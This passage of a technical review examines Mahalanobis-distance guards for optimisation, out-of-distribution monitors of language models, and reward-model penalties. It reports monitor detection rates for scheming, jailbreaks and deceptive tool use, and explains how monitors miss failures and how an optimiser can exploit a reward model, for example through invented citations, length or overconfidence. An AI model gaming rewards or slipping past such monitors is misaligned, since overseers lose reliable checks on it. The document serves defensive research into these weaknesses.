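On Peaks and Qing, predictions were less accurate with the isolation forest than with no constraint. These results are medians, whereas Shi and colleagues reported averages, so the effect sizes are not directly comparable.

The extended hull, Zhu and Burer's own method, treats each recorded design and its outcome as a single point. A new design and its predicted outcome must together be a weighted average of these points. A design near the data can therefore still be ruled out if its predicted outcome is too good to be consistent with the outcomes recorded around it. When designs were clustered around the minimum, this method had the lowest median prediction error on all seven functions.

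With uniform data, the isolation forest's designs were closest to the true minimum on four of the seven functions, although it never had the lowest prediction error. Anyone choosing a constraint would therefore need to decide whether good designs or accurate predictions matter more. The isolation forest was too slow for Zhu and Burer's tests with 20 variables, where a single experiment could take over half an hour. A Mahalanobis constraint adds only one quadratic inequality, whatever the size of the dataset.

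No later study seems to have compared the Mahalanobis constraint with these alternatives on equal terms. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) still lists a systematic comparison of such regions as an open question.

### Medical and industrial data

With real data, nobody can calculate the true optimum, but one can still check whether a proposed design makes sense. Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt (2022), in *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles*, fitted a linear model to ten measurements from diabetes patients and searched for the values that maximised predicted disease progression. The optimiser returned high LDL cholesterol with low total cholesterol, which is impossible because the total includes LDL. The reported figures imply a Mahalanobis distance of about 50, compared with about 7 for the most unusual patient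 in the training data, so any reasonable threshold would have ruled out this solution.

Smaller violations are harder to detect. Ash and colleagues simulated Gaussian data with known covariance and tested a shrinkage version of the squared Mahalanobis distance. It flagged fewer than 5% of ordinary points but missed many mild violations. With 100 variables and far fewer than 100 samples, it missed most violations, though it improved as the sample grew.

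In *Neural Network-enabled Domain-consistent Robust Optimisation for Global CO2 Reduction Potential*, Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2025) used a Mahalanobis constraint to tune a gas power plant, with neural networks trained on 577 operating records. Without the constraint, the optimiser predicted efficiencies outside the plant's normal range and paired a fuel flow with an incompatible compressor pressure. Adding the constraint kept the settings within the recorded pattern. The predictions then matched plant data to within 0.5%, and efficiency was on average 0.76 percentage points higher than in the plant's usual operation at the same output.

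Settings can satisfy the Mahalanobis constraint and still be in a region where the model is inaccurate. Ansar, Ashraf and colleagues (2026), in *Two-stage Residual Learning for Modelling Strength-Informed Optimisation of Thermal Systems*, trained a second neural network to predict the first one's errors, and used held-out data to choose how large a predicted error should trigger a warning. In a simulated oil refinery with seven inputs, many of the optimised settings satisfied the constraint but triggered the warning. The warning is a prediction and could also be wrong, but it is based on the model's observed errors, which the Mahalanobis distance doesn't use.

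Where an accurate but slow simulator is available, the Mahalanobis distance can help decide when to run it. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) computes this distance for the optimiser's best shape and gives it a percentile rank relative to the training shapes. The system can accept the prediction when the rank is low, and runs the simulator on the shape when it is high.

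## Where neural representations depart from a Gaussian

Shi and colleagues drew many of their designs from a Gaussian, so an ellipsoid suited the shape of their data. The features inside a neural network follow whatever distribution training produces. The Mahalanobis distance is still easy to compute, since any sample of features has a mean and a covariance matrix, but these can miss much of the shape of a non-Gaussian distribution. The same distance can therefore correspond to an ordinary response in one representation and a very strange one in another.

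Most of the evidence comes from out-of-distribution detection. Researchers fit the distance to a network's features for ordinary inputs, then check whether unusual inputs are further away. Good results mean that the distance ranks inputs well, but a chi-squared threshold can still flag forty times as many ordinary inputs as it should, so the threshold needs a separate check.

### Separate clusters

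Suppose one feature is about −5 for refusals and about +5 for other answers, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and the reference sample has equal numbers of each. The overall mean is 0 and the overall standard deviation is 5.1. A response at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, although almost no reference response is near it. Typical refusals and typical other answers both have a distance of about 1. A response at 13 is eight within-group standard deviations above the mean for other answers, yet its distance is 2.55, just inside the 99% threshold of 2.58 for a single feature.

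Lee and colleagues dealt with clusters in 2018 by giving each class its own mean, as Müller and Hein (2025) recount in *Mahalanobis++*. Their method was for image classifiers, whose training images come with class labels. It uses one covariance matrix Σ for the variation within classes, and takes the distance to the nearest class mean:

d(x)² = smallest value over classes c of (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c)

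In the example, the response at 0 now has a distance of 5 and the response at 13 has a distance of 8.

Talur and colleagues could use this method because their chatbot had a fixed list of request types. SFT responses usually aren't labelled by type, and IBL uses a single mean for all of them. A developer could look for clusters automatically with a Gaussian mixture, which fits several Gaussians to the data. Müller and Hein note that mixtures have worked on small tasks when the network's training was changed, but that attempts to add them to existing large image classifiers have so far failed.

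Ren and colleagues proposed another repair in 2021, the relative Mahalanobis distance. It subtracts the squared distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the data:

relative distance = smallest value over classes c of [d_c(x)² − d₀(x)²]

Here d_c is the distance from the mean of class c and d₀ is the distance from the overall mean, each computed with its own covariance matrix. In a direction where the variance within classes is 1, the class means coincide if the overall variance is also 1, so the two terms cancel. If the overall variance is 20 and the class mean is near the overall mean, the subtraction removes only about a twentieth of the squared deviation. The relative distance therefore depends mainly on directions that separate the classes.

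That can help a detector ignore irrelevant variation, but it makes the relative distance awkward as a penalty. Bizarre formatting, for example, would not be penalised if formatting did not differ between the groups. With only one group, as in IBL, the two terms would be identical and the penalty would be zero for every response.

### Prompts and topics

A covariance matrix pooled over many prompts includes variation between prompts as well as among answers to the same prompt. If each source accounts for half the variance in each of 128 directions, an ordinary response has a squared distance of about 128, with 64 from the prompt and 64 from the answer.

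A prompt whose contribution is twice as far from the mean as usual adds 256 to the squared distance instead of 64. The 99% threshold is about 168, so almost every answer to that prompt looks like an outlier, including the SFT model's own.

The prompt contributes the same amount to the squared distance of every answer to it, so it need not change their ranking. But it does affect how much a strange answer adds to an unsquared penalty. For an ordinary prompt, raising the answer's contribution from 64 to 128 adds 2.5 to the distance. For the unusual prompt, the same change adds only 1.7. The penalty is therefore weaker on unusual prompts, where the reward model may well be less accurate.

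Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured an extreme version of this effect. They built a monitor that adds a Mahalanobis distance to the score of a guard model, a language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They set the monitor's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations. The monitor flagged 98.4% of safe conversations translated into Swahili, while the guard model alone flagged none.

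Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference sample reduced the false alarms to 7.6% without reducing the share of unsafe conversations that the monitor caught. A few examples can have a large effect because they add variance in the direction they share. If 20 of n reference samples have the same displacement from the mean, that displacement adds at most about n/20 to the squared distance, however large it is.

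A more general remedy is to compare each response with several SFT responses to the same prompt. The developer subtracts the SFT responses' average features from the response's features and uses a covariance matrix fitted to the variation among answers to the same prompt. With eight SFT responses per prompt, errors in the average would add about 12.5% to an ordinary response's squared distance, which the developer can easily allow for when setting the threshold.

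### Unequal norms and heavy tails

Features can also depart from a Gaussian when they vary more in every direction for some kinds of response than for others. For example, 128 uncorrelated features with a mean of zero might each have a variance of 0.5 for half the responses and 1.5 for the other half. The average variance is 1, so the covariance matrix is the same as if each feature had a variance of 1 for all responses.

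| Group | Average d² | Standard deviation of d² | Share above 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 0.5 | 64 | 8 | almost 0% |
| Variance 1.5 | 192 | 24 | 84% |
| All responses | 128 | 66 | 42% |

The threshold should flag 1% of ordinary responses but flags 42%. If SFT responses had this distribution, MOP could be 42% before any reinforcement learning, unless the team's filter happened to correct it.

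The problem is hard to see in any single feature. About 1.8% of each feature's values fall outside the range that would contain 99% of them if they were Gaussian. The mismatch is much larger for d² because a response with high variance has high variance in all 128 features at once.

The penalty also differs between the groups, because typical distances are about 8 in the low-variance group and 13.9 in the high-variance group. IBL's weight of 0.1 would therefore subtract roughly 0.6 points more from the reward of high-variance responses. That is more than three times the 0.17-point difference in penalty between an ordinary response and one at the 99% threshold when the features are Gaussian.

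Müller and Hein found departures of about this size in image classifiers. One of them, SwinV2-B, classifies 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly. When they set its distance threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images, it also accepted 58.2% of the images in NINCO, a dataset with no images from ImageNet's classes. A less accurate classifier, a vision transformer trained with the augreg recipe, accepted only 31.3%.

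The difference seems to come from the norms (lengths) of the feature vectors. In a Gaussian with many features, the norms are all close to the same value. SwinV2-B's norms varied far more, both between and within classes, and its features had more extreme values than a Gaussian would. The augreg model's norms were roughly as expected for a Gaussian.

Müller and Hein also measured the average squared relative difference between each class's variances and the shared ones. This was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the augreg model. In the 128-feature example it would be 0.25, since each group's variances are 50% above or below the shared value.

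In SwinV2-B, images with small feature norms had small distances whether or not they were ordinary. Black or single-colour images often produce weak activations, so their distances can be small even though they are obvious outliers. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests on synthetic images like these and counted a test as failed if the threshold accepted at least 10% of the images. SwinV2-B failed 10 tests, and a classifier based on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, failed 14.

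### Dividing by the norm

Müller and Hein's fix, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its norm before computing the means, covariance matrix and distances. With this change, SwinV2-B and the CLIP model passed all 17 synthetic tests. SwinV2-B's variance score fell from 0.26 to 0.12, and its features became closer to Gaussian.

The table gives the percentage of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary images, averaged over five sets of outliers. Lower is better.

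| Classifier | Plain | Relative | Normalised | Relative and normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 models | 42.5 | 41.8 | 34.9 | 38.9 |
| SwinV2-B | 41.6 | 36.9 | 26.7 | 30.6 |
| ViT-B, augreg | 25.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 31.5 |
| ResNet50 | 49.5 | 62.5 | 52.0 | 70.4 |

Normalisation helped 41 of the 44 models. The exceptions were ResNet50 and two augreg models, whose norms were already well behaved. The average improvement was 7.6 points, or about 6.6 without one model whose rate fell from 95.5% to 44.5%.

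The relative distance improved results only slightly on average, and did much worse than the plain distance on ResNet50. On NINCO alone, it was about 4.6 points better than the plain distance, while normalisation was 10.9 points better. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, also found that the relative distance usually helped, most of all for models that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet. A developer would have to test the relative distance on the particular representation they use.

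Normalisation need not be all or nothing. Janiak and colleagues divide each vector z by a power of its norm:

z / ‖z‖^β

With β = 0 the vectors don't change, and with β = 1 every vector has a norm of 1. With β = 0.5, norms of 10 and 40 become 3.2 and 6.3, so their ratio falls from four to two. The best β differed between models and datasets.

To choose β without any examples of outliers, the team multiplied two measures of the ordinary data. One is the local intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which a point's nearest neighbours spread out. The other is how steeply the variances within classes decline from largest to smallest. Models with a lower product tended to detect outliers better, and choosing β by this product typically worked better than fixing it at 0 or 1.

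Normalising the vectors also discards the information in their length. In the 128-feature example, every normalised vector would have the same norm and no direction would be more common than any other, so d² would be exactly 128 for every response. Normalisation helps only if unusual responses differ in direction from typical ones. It is also riskier in a penalty than in a detector, because a linear reward can keep growing as a vector gets longer while the normalised distance stays the same.

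### Dominant directions and nearly constant ones

A representation's variance is often concentrated in a few directions, which distorts straight-line distances. *Enhancing Two Steps Textual Anomaly Detection through Anisotropy Mitigation* (2026) describes how the geometry of pre-trained text embeddings can hinder distance-based anomaly detectors. In its tests, a simple adjustment to the embeddings significantly improved detection. The Mahalanobis distance already makes such an adjustment by dividing each direction by its variance, but this has side effects in the directions with the most and least variance.

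A response can move a long way in a high-variance direction and incur little penalty. Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a guard model with 32 billion parameters and found that ordinary conversations, safe and unsafe, lay mostly along a single line. Flattering and controlling responses also lay along it, although the guard model had not been trained on either. Conversations involving insecure code or deception about software tools were further from the line. They concluded that the Mahalanobis distance helps most with failures far from the line.

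That conclusion rests on relative improvements, which look very large when the starting point is close to zero. Adding the distance raised detection of insecure code from 0% to 3.2%, and detection of deception about missing tools from 0.6% to 3.6%. Detection of flattery rose more in absolute terms, from 55.7% to 62.2%. The biggest absolute gains were for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), from 32.0% to 54.2%, and for scheming, from 24.8% to 43.4%. Distance from the line doesn't predict the absolute gains well.

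Tiny changes along low-variance directions can dominate the distance. If a direction has a variance of one millionth, a shift of 0.01 along it adds 100 to d². With 128 features, this raises the d² of an average response from 128 to 228, well past the threshold. A change in numerical precision between fitting the covariance matrix and using it might cause such a shift. Adding 0.001 to every variance reduces the contribution from 100 to about 0.1.

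Nearly constant directions may also contain the most useful signal. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how a language model's activations change from one layer to the next. The clearest signs of misbehaviour were in dimensions that hardly vary on clean inputs, so the method divides each dimension by its standard deviation to amplify these signs. Adding a large constant to the variances would suppress them along with the noise.

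Janiak and colleagues tested how much each part of the spectrum matters by computing the distance using only the highest-variance or only the lowest-variance directions. Some image models nearly reached their best performance with just a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the spectrum. One vision transformer did best using mainly its low-variance directions. No single rule for dropping or boosting directions would have suited all of these models, so the developer has to tune the added constant, preferably on examples of the failures they want to catch.

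### Response length

A response's length can affect its distance even if its content is unremarkable. One reason is that some systems represent a response by the mean of its tokens' activations, and a mean over more tokens varies less. If the tokens were independent, the means for 100-token responses would have three times the variance of those for 300-token responses.

A reference sample with equal numbers of short and long responses would reproduce the 128-feature example exactly. The threshold would flag 84% of the short responses and almost none of the long ones, so a penalty would favour long responses. Real tokens are not independent, so the effect should be smaller but in the same direction. The penalty would then not correct a reward model already biased towards long answers, at least over ordinary lengths.

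Using only the last token's activations avoids this averaging. In Feng and colleagues' tests with a guard model of 9 billion parameters, a distance based on the last token raised average detection from 38.8% to 44.8%, while one based on the mean of all tokens raised it to 39.3%. They say the last token works better because training uses it to decide whether a conversation is safe, and because only the last token can draw on the whole conversation. They did not measure how much of the difference was due to length.

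Length can also make a detector look better than it is. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, compared detectors before and after matching ordinary and unusual texts for length. One detector, which measures how spread out and changeable a text's internal representations are, ranked spam above ordinary messages 91.9% of the time. After matching, this fell to 53.0%, barely better than chance, so the detector had mostly been picking up length.

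The Mahalanobis distance in the same tests did not have this problem. It ranked spam above ordinary messages 82.8% of the time before matching and 84.8% after. The tests computed this distance from nine features that summarise how a text's representation changes from layer to layer, so the result may not hold for a reward model's raw activations. Developers can run the same check on their own reference data by comparing distances among responses of similar length.

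### Distances that point the wrong way

Saghir's main finding was that the Mahalanobis distance can rate unusual texts as more typical than ordinary ones, even when the features contain useful information. For each task, he fitted the distance to 200 to 250 ordinary texts, using features from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. He compared it with a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of hate speech and toxic chat. All the comparisons below used texts matched for length. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each method ranked an unusual text above an ordinary one, where chance is 50%.

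| Unusual texts | Mahalanobis distance | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 44.4 | 64.4 |
| Toxic chat | 45.7 | 65.6 |

The toxic chat result could be chance, but the hate speech result is harder to attribute to chance. Saghir then fixed the method before testing it on two new collections. The distance ranked toxic news comments above harmless ones 46.7% of the time, with a 95% interval of 44.8% to 48.7%. It ranked ironic tweets above other tweets 43.5% of the time, although a classifier trained on the same features reached 61.4%.

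The explanation follows from splitting a group's average squared distance into two parts:

average d² = squared distance of the group's centre + spread of the group around its centre

In the hate-speech test, the unusual texts were centred further from the reference mean than ordinary texts, which added 0.38 to their average squared distance. But they also varied less, which subtracted 2.08, so their average squared distance was 1.69 lower than that of ordinary texts. Spam was centred further out and varied more than ordinary texts, so the distance correctly ranked it as more unusual.

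To test this explanation, Saghir moved the unusual texts' feature vectors away from their own centre until both groups had the same spread. The distance then ranked hate speech above ordinary texts 54.5% of the time and toxic chat 57.2% of the time. For spam, matching the spread required pulling the vectors together, which lowered the rate from 74.2% to 63.6%. The adjustment explains the reversal, but it isn't a practical fix because it uses the labels.

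The same split shows how an average distance can mislead. With 128 features, the average squared distance is ordinarily 128. A group with half the usual variance contributes only 64 from its spread, but if its centre is eight standard deviations from the reference mean, that adds another 64 and the average is still 128. Reinforcement learning can make a policy's responses more alike, so a steady average distance during training is weak evidence that the policy has not shifted. Tracking the distance of the policy's average feature vector separately would reveal the shift.

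In ten other comparisons, the distance ranked unusual texts correctly in five and gave inconclusive results in five. When the unusual texts differed in topic, it ranked them higher 68.7% of the time for AG News and 79.2% for DBpedia, two collections of texts sorted by topic. In these features, an unfamiliar topic increased the distance more reliably than toxic content did, which fits the concern about pooling prompts.

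Normalising the feature vectors raised the result for news comments from 46.7% to 52.1%, but the interval still included chance. Saghir's models had at most 4 billion parameters, and he used labelled examples to choose the nine features. The reversals remained when he chose the features again without labels from the task being tested. The experiments show that reversals can happen in language models, but not how common they are in reward models.

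### Catching new kinds of failure

Feng and colleagues' MOOD benchmark gives more favourable evidence on large models. They trained guard models on a deliberately narrow set of about 85,000 safe and unsafe conversations, then tested them on seven kinds of failure missing from that set. Their monitor adds a weighted Mahalanobis distance to the guard model's score. They chose the largest weight that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so they did not use the new failures for tuning.

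The table gives the percentage of each kind that the monitors caught. The base model was Gemma 2 9B, and the threshold flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

| Failure | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 64.7 |
| Deception about missing tools | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 53.8 |
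| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 87.8 |

The Mahalanobis distance helped with every kind of failure. The published average rose from 38.8% to 44.8%, but it includes familiar unsafe conversations. For the seven new kinds alone, the average rose from 31.3% to 38.1%. Five guard models combined did slightly worse than a single one because their scores were highly correlated.

Adding perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, raised the average for the new kinds of failure to 39.2%. With both additions, a monitor based on a 1.5-billion-parameter model caught 29.9% of the new failures, slightly more than the 28.5% caught by a 32-billion-parameter guard model on its own.

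The three kinds of failure involving code or tools remained almost undetected. Feng and colleagues suggest that a network's representation can merge things that training did not require it to distinguish. If insecure code produces nearly the same features as an ordinary conversation, no distance computed from those features will separate them, whether or not the features are Gaussian.

The size of the improvement also depends on the false-alarm rate. The distance added 12.2 points to average detection when 2% of ordinary conversations could be flagged, but only 1.2 points when the limit was 0.5%. (The figures in this comparison differ slightly from the main results at 1%.) A few ordinary conversations with very large distances may explain the smaller gain, since a strict threshold has to be above nearly all ordinary conversations.

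### Separate fits for a robot's planned actions

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) studies robot controllers that plan a short sequence of movements from camera images and a written instruction. Each position in the sequence has its own feature vector just before the final layer. The team fits a Gaussian with its own mean and covariance matrix for each position, adding a small constant to the variances, and uses the largest of the squared Mahalanobis distances as the warning score.

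They found that fitting each position separately worked better than pooling them, and suggest that the features are distributed differently at each position. The models also start from random noise when planning, which would add variation unrelated to what the robot sees, so the team always computes the features from the same noise sample.

A second detector compares each new plan with the overlapping part of the previous one, on the theory that a failing robot's plans keep changing. The full system raises an alarm if either detector exceeds its threshold. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve for four real-world tasks with a model called X-VLA. The area is 1 for a detector that ranks every failure above every success. The last row gives the best of three methods that need more computation, each using 32 samples per step.

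| Detector | Blocks | Drawer | Cups | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Plan consistency | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Both combined | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Best expensive method | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The Mahalanobis distance matched or nearly matched the best compute-intensive method on three tasks and was clearly worse on Cups. With a larger model, π0.5, it scored 0.73 on Blocks, 0.69 on Drawer and 0.58 on Cups. Even a perfect measure of unfamiliarity would miss failures in situations that look familiar and raise false alarms when the robot succeeds in unfamiliar ones.

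### Useful rankings with unreliable thresholds

None of these detectors needed exactly Gaussian features to be useful. A ranking depends only on which candidate is further away, so distortions that preserve the order don't change it. If the Gaussian assumption were the main limit on detection, a more flexible description of the features should help a lot.

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI lab, fine-tuned "quirky" language models to switch between two modes of answering. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes how they trained a normalising flow, a network that transforms activations into a variable with a simple known distribution, and used its output as features for detecting anomalies. According to EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, this only matched the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. The team called its overall results discouraging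 because models could behave in clearly anomalous ways without any of the methods reliably detecting it.

A chi-squared threshold relies on the features being Gaussian, so it is safer to set the threshold from the distances of held-out ordinary candidates. Seligmann and colleagues do this with conformal calibration, which requires no assumption about the features' distribution. In its simplest form, a developer measures the distances of 999 such candidates and uses the 990th smallest as the threshold. A new candidate from the same source then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it.

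This guarantee covers ordinary candidates as a whole, not each kind separately. In the 128-feature example, the calibrated threshold would be about 244 instead of 168, and would flag 2% of the high-variance group and practically none of the low-variance group. A response from the low-variance group, where d² is typically 64, would need nearly four times its usual squared distance to be flagged. Calibrating separately for different lengths or types of prompt would help if the developer can identify the groups and has enough ordinary responses in each.

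Calibration doesn't fix a penalty, because a penalty depends on the size of the distance and not just on whether it exceeds a threshold. Replacing the distance with its percentile among ordinary responses would give it the same meaning whatever the distribution, but every response beyond the most distant ordinary one would be at the 100th percentile, so the penalty would not increase as responses moved even further away.

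## What an optimiser can still exploit at a small distance

Even if the features were exactly Gaussian and the threshold flagged exactly 1% of ordinary responses, the Mahalanobis distance could still be a poor guard. Tests of outlier detection use a fixed set of unusual inputs chosen without regard to the distance, whereas an optimiser searches for its own candidates and keeps those with the highest penalised scores. Suppose a detector catches 99% of bad candidates and a search produces 1,000 of them. About ten will pass, and the search can select one of these if its score is high enough.

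### One direction among 128

The squared distance, d², sums contributions from every direction, so ordinary variation in most directions can hide a large deviation in one. Suppose there are 128 independent Gaussian features, each with mean zero and standard deviation one, and the reward depends on only one of them. Ordinary responses then have an average d² of 128, and the 99% threshold is 168.

As in the earlier example with 256 samples, best-of-n selection barely changes d². The best of 1,000 samples is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean in the reward direction, and its expected d² is just under 138. A filter at the threshold would discard only 3% or 4% of these selected responses, although each is the highest of 1,000 in the only direction that affects the reward.

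If the other 127 features stay typical, a response can move about 6.4 standard deviations along one feature before its squared distance reaches the threshold, because 127 + 6.4² ≈ 168. Best-of-n selection would need roughly ten billion samples to get that far, but reinforcement learning has no such limit.

An optimiser can go further by setting the other features to their means. The reward direction can then account for all of the 168, which allows a shift of almost 13 standard deviations. The linear derivation for a hard limit gives this same solution, because moving in any other direction adds distance without adding reward. At IBL's weight of 0.1, such a response would lose only 0.17 points more than an ordinary one, and a response 11 standard deviations out would lose slightly less.

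Actual text may never produce such a vector, so these figures describe what the guard permits, not what a policy would do. The table shows how the permitted shift grows with the number of features. Its last column is for a different guard, which limits each feature separately and also flags 1% of ordinary responses.

| Features | 99% threshold for d² | Largest shift, others typical | Largest shift, others at their means | Largest shift, separate limits |
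|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 23 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| 128 | 168 | 6.4 | 13.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,107 | 10.4 | 33.3 | 4.4 |

Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010) show in *Global testing under sparse alternatives* that, to reliably detect a shift in one of p features, a test on the sum of squares needs the shift to be at least about p^(1/4). A test on the largest single feature needs only about √(2 log p), which grows much more slowly. But separate limits on each feature work well only if the reward depends on one or a few of the tested features. If it depends equally on all 128, a shift of 6.4 standard deviations moves each feature by less than 0.6.

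*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) introduced the relative distance and reports this dilution in an image classifier. Images from unfamiliar classes were further out than ordinary ones in the 120 directions with the most variance, but about equally far in the rest. The remaining directions contributed so much to the total that an unfamiliar image had a larger distance than an ordinary one only 75% of the time.

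Replacing the Gaussians with a more flexible model raised this to just 76%, so the shape of the distribution was not the main problem. In a simulation with Gaussian features and only one informative direction, the figure was 83%.

### Remedies for dilution

Using fewer features makes the limit tighter, as the table shows. *ReMaD* (2026) keeps only the directions with the most variance, to avoid magnifying noise. In *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (2023), two directions were enough to rank unusual scans above ordinary ones 90% of the time. But the penalty doesn't cover the discarded directions, as with the pseudoinverse. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) presents evidence that low-variance directions help reveal anomalies.

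It is also hard to know which directions to keep. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, chose them using examples of the outliers they wanted to detect, which improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the directions that worked best for one set of outliers worsened detection of other sets. A developer usually doesn't know in advance which weakness an optimiser will find.

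A developer can also give more weight to directions that affect the reward. If the reward direction counts ten times as much in d² and the developer recalibrates the threshold, the largest permitted shift in the 128-feature example falls from 13 to about 4.5. With a linear reward, though, this is close to capping the score, which blocks real improvements as well as false ones.

Quality can also still change below a cap. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a method that holds the proxy reward near a chosen value. The gold reward continued to change even while the proxy reward stayed near that value.

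A developer can also flag distances that are too small. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed testing whether inputs are about as probable as ordinary ones, so that unusually probable inputs also count as suspicious. They give the example of a Gaussian over images centred on plain grey, where the grey image has the highest density but samples never look like it.

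Flagging unusually small distances as well as large ones helps detect some outliers. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, fitted a single Gaussian to photographs of animals and vehicles. Pictures of house numbers were nearly always closer to the mean than the photographs, so the ordinary distance ranked them as more unusual only 2% of the time. Flagging both extremes raised this to 76%, but for pictures of faces it lowered the rate from 77% to 69%.

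A lower limit on the total would not catch the response with a shift of 13, because its d² of 168 is within the normal range. The response is suspicious because the other 127 features contribute nothing to that total, whereas they contribute at least 93 in 99% of ordinary responses. Requiring them to contribute at least 93 leaves 75 for the reward direction and reduces the largest shift from 13 to 8.7. Wang and colleagues give a similar example, an artificial outlier that repeats the same two values throughout. Its total is ordinary, but a test for correlations between the values detects it.

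### When good and bad candidates share a representation

Feng and colleagues suggest that a network can merge insecure code with ordinary conversations. This would be an example of feature collapse, a term van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) use in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. In their two-dimensional example, a network learned to separate two clusters of points by squeezing the whole plane almost onto a line, so a point from an empty part of the plane ended up on top of the training data.

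They also tested image classifiers that report more uncertainty for features far from the training data. One classified 93.6% of ordinary images correctly, but it reported higher uncertainty for a house number than for an ordinary image only 49.8% of the time, no better than chance. Another, constrained so that its features had to change roughly in proportion to the input, did so 95.9% of the time. The two also had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference. Van Amersfoort and colleagues warn that compressing the features to 25 dimensions increases the risk of collapse, which is a drawback of using fewer features as a remedy.

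Collapse can result from training that works as intended. If a network learns to diagnose diseases only from X-rays, recording that an image is an X-ray doesn't help it tell one disease from another. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves that an ideal information bottleneck discards such features completely. In one example, a detector that accepted 95% of medical images also accepted 53% of handwritten digits.

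InfoRM's encoder is also an information bottleneck. If every study cited in the preference data were real, training would not reward the encoder for representing whether a study exists. An answer citing an invented study could then have the same latent vector as an answer citing a real one. The proof is about classifiers, so extending it to reward models is plausible but still needs testing.

Classifiers can also fail to separate similar things. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance ranked the dogs as more unusual only 53.7% of the time. With larger networks, they trained a linear classifier on labelled ordinary images and outliers. Even this could not fully separate the harder outliers, so a better distance would probably not have solved the problem. Jacobsen,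 Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that images with entirely different content can produce identical network outputs.

If the reward and the distance both come from the collapsed representation, the good and bad candidates get the same penalised score, so the optimiser has no incentive to choose one over the other. Reinforcement learning may settle on whichever is easier to produce, and inventing a citation is easier than recalling a real one. The problem is worse if the reward depends on details that the distance features omit, because the policy can change those details to gain reward without any penalty.

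Yang and colleagues address collapse with two detectors. One uses features from a general-purpose network not trained on the narrow task, and the other uses features from the specialised network. On its own, the general-purpose detector wrongly accepted only 0.9% of images from other domains, but 79.7% of images from unfamiliar classes in the same domain. A reward model could similarly use two distances, one measured in its own representation and the other in that of a general language model.

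### Errors among ordinary candidates

Reward models also misjudge responses that really are ordinary. Dai and colleagues compared a proxy with a gold reward model on pairs of responses produced during reinforcement learning. They classified a response as supported if every token was a plausible continuation according to a model of the reward model's training data. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of supported pairs and 58.1% of unsupported ones. Staying near the data helps a lot, but the proxy still misjudged about one in four supported pairs.

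Some of these errors are systematic, so an optimiser can exploit them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes writing style, especially length, as the most common target. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on correct answers to school mathematics problems, with a version of about 170 words and a wordier one of about 480 for each answer. All five models had a length bias. An older model scored the long versions higher, while several newer ones scored them lower, sometimes so much lower that a short wrong answer outscored a long correct one.

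Fein and colleagues also added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. When they hedged the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. A policy could exploit this preference just by sounding more certain, which is common in ordinary responses.

A distance penalty does little to discourage such changes. With the earlier bonus of 0.3 points per standard deviation of length, a policy that makes its answers two standard deviations longer gains 0.6 points. With 128 features, the change raises the average d² from 128 to 132, which adds about 0.18 to the distance. At IBL's weight, this increases the penalty by 0.018 points, less than a thirtieth of the gain.

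Tracking the policy's average feature vector would reveal the shift. The average over 1,000 ordinary responses has an expected squared distance of 0.13 from the mean. If all the responses are two standard deviations longer, this rises to about 4.1. A developer would still need to judge whether the longer answers were better.

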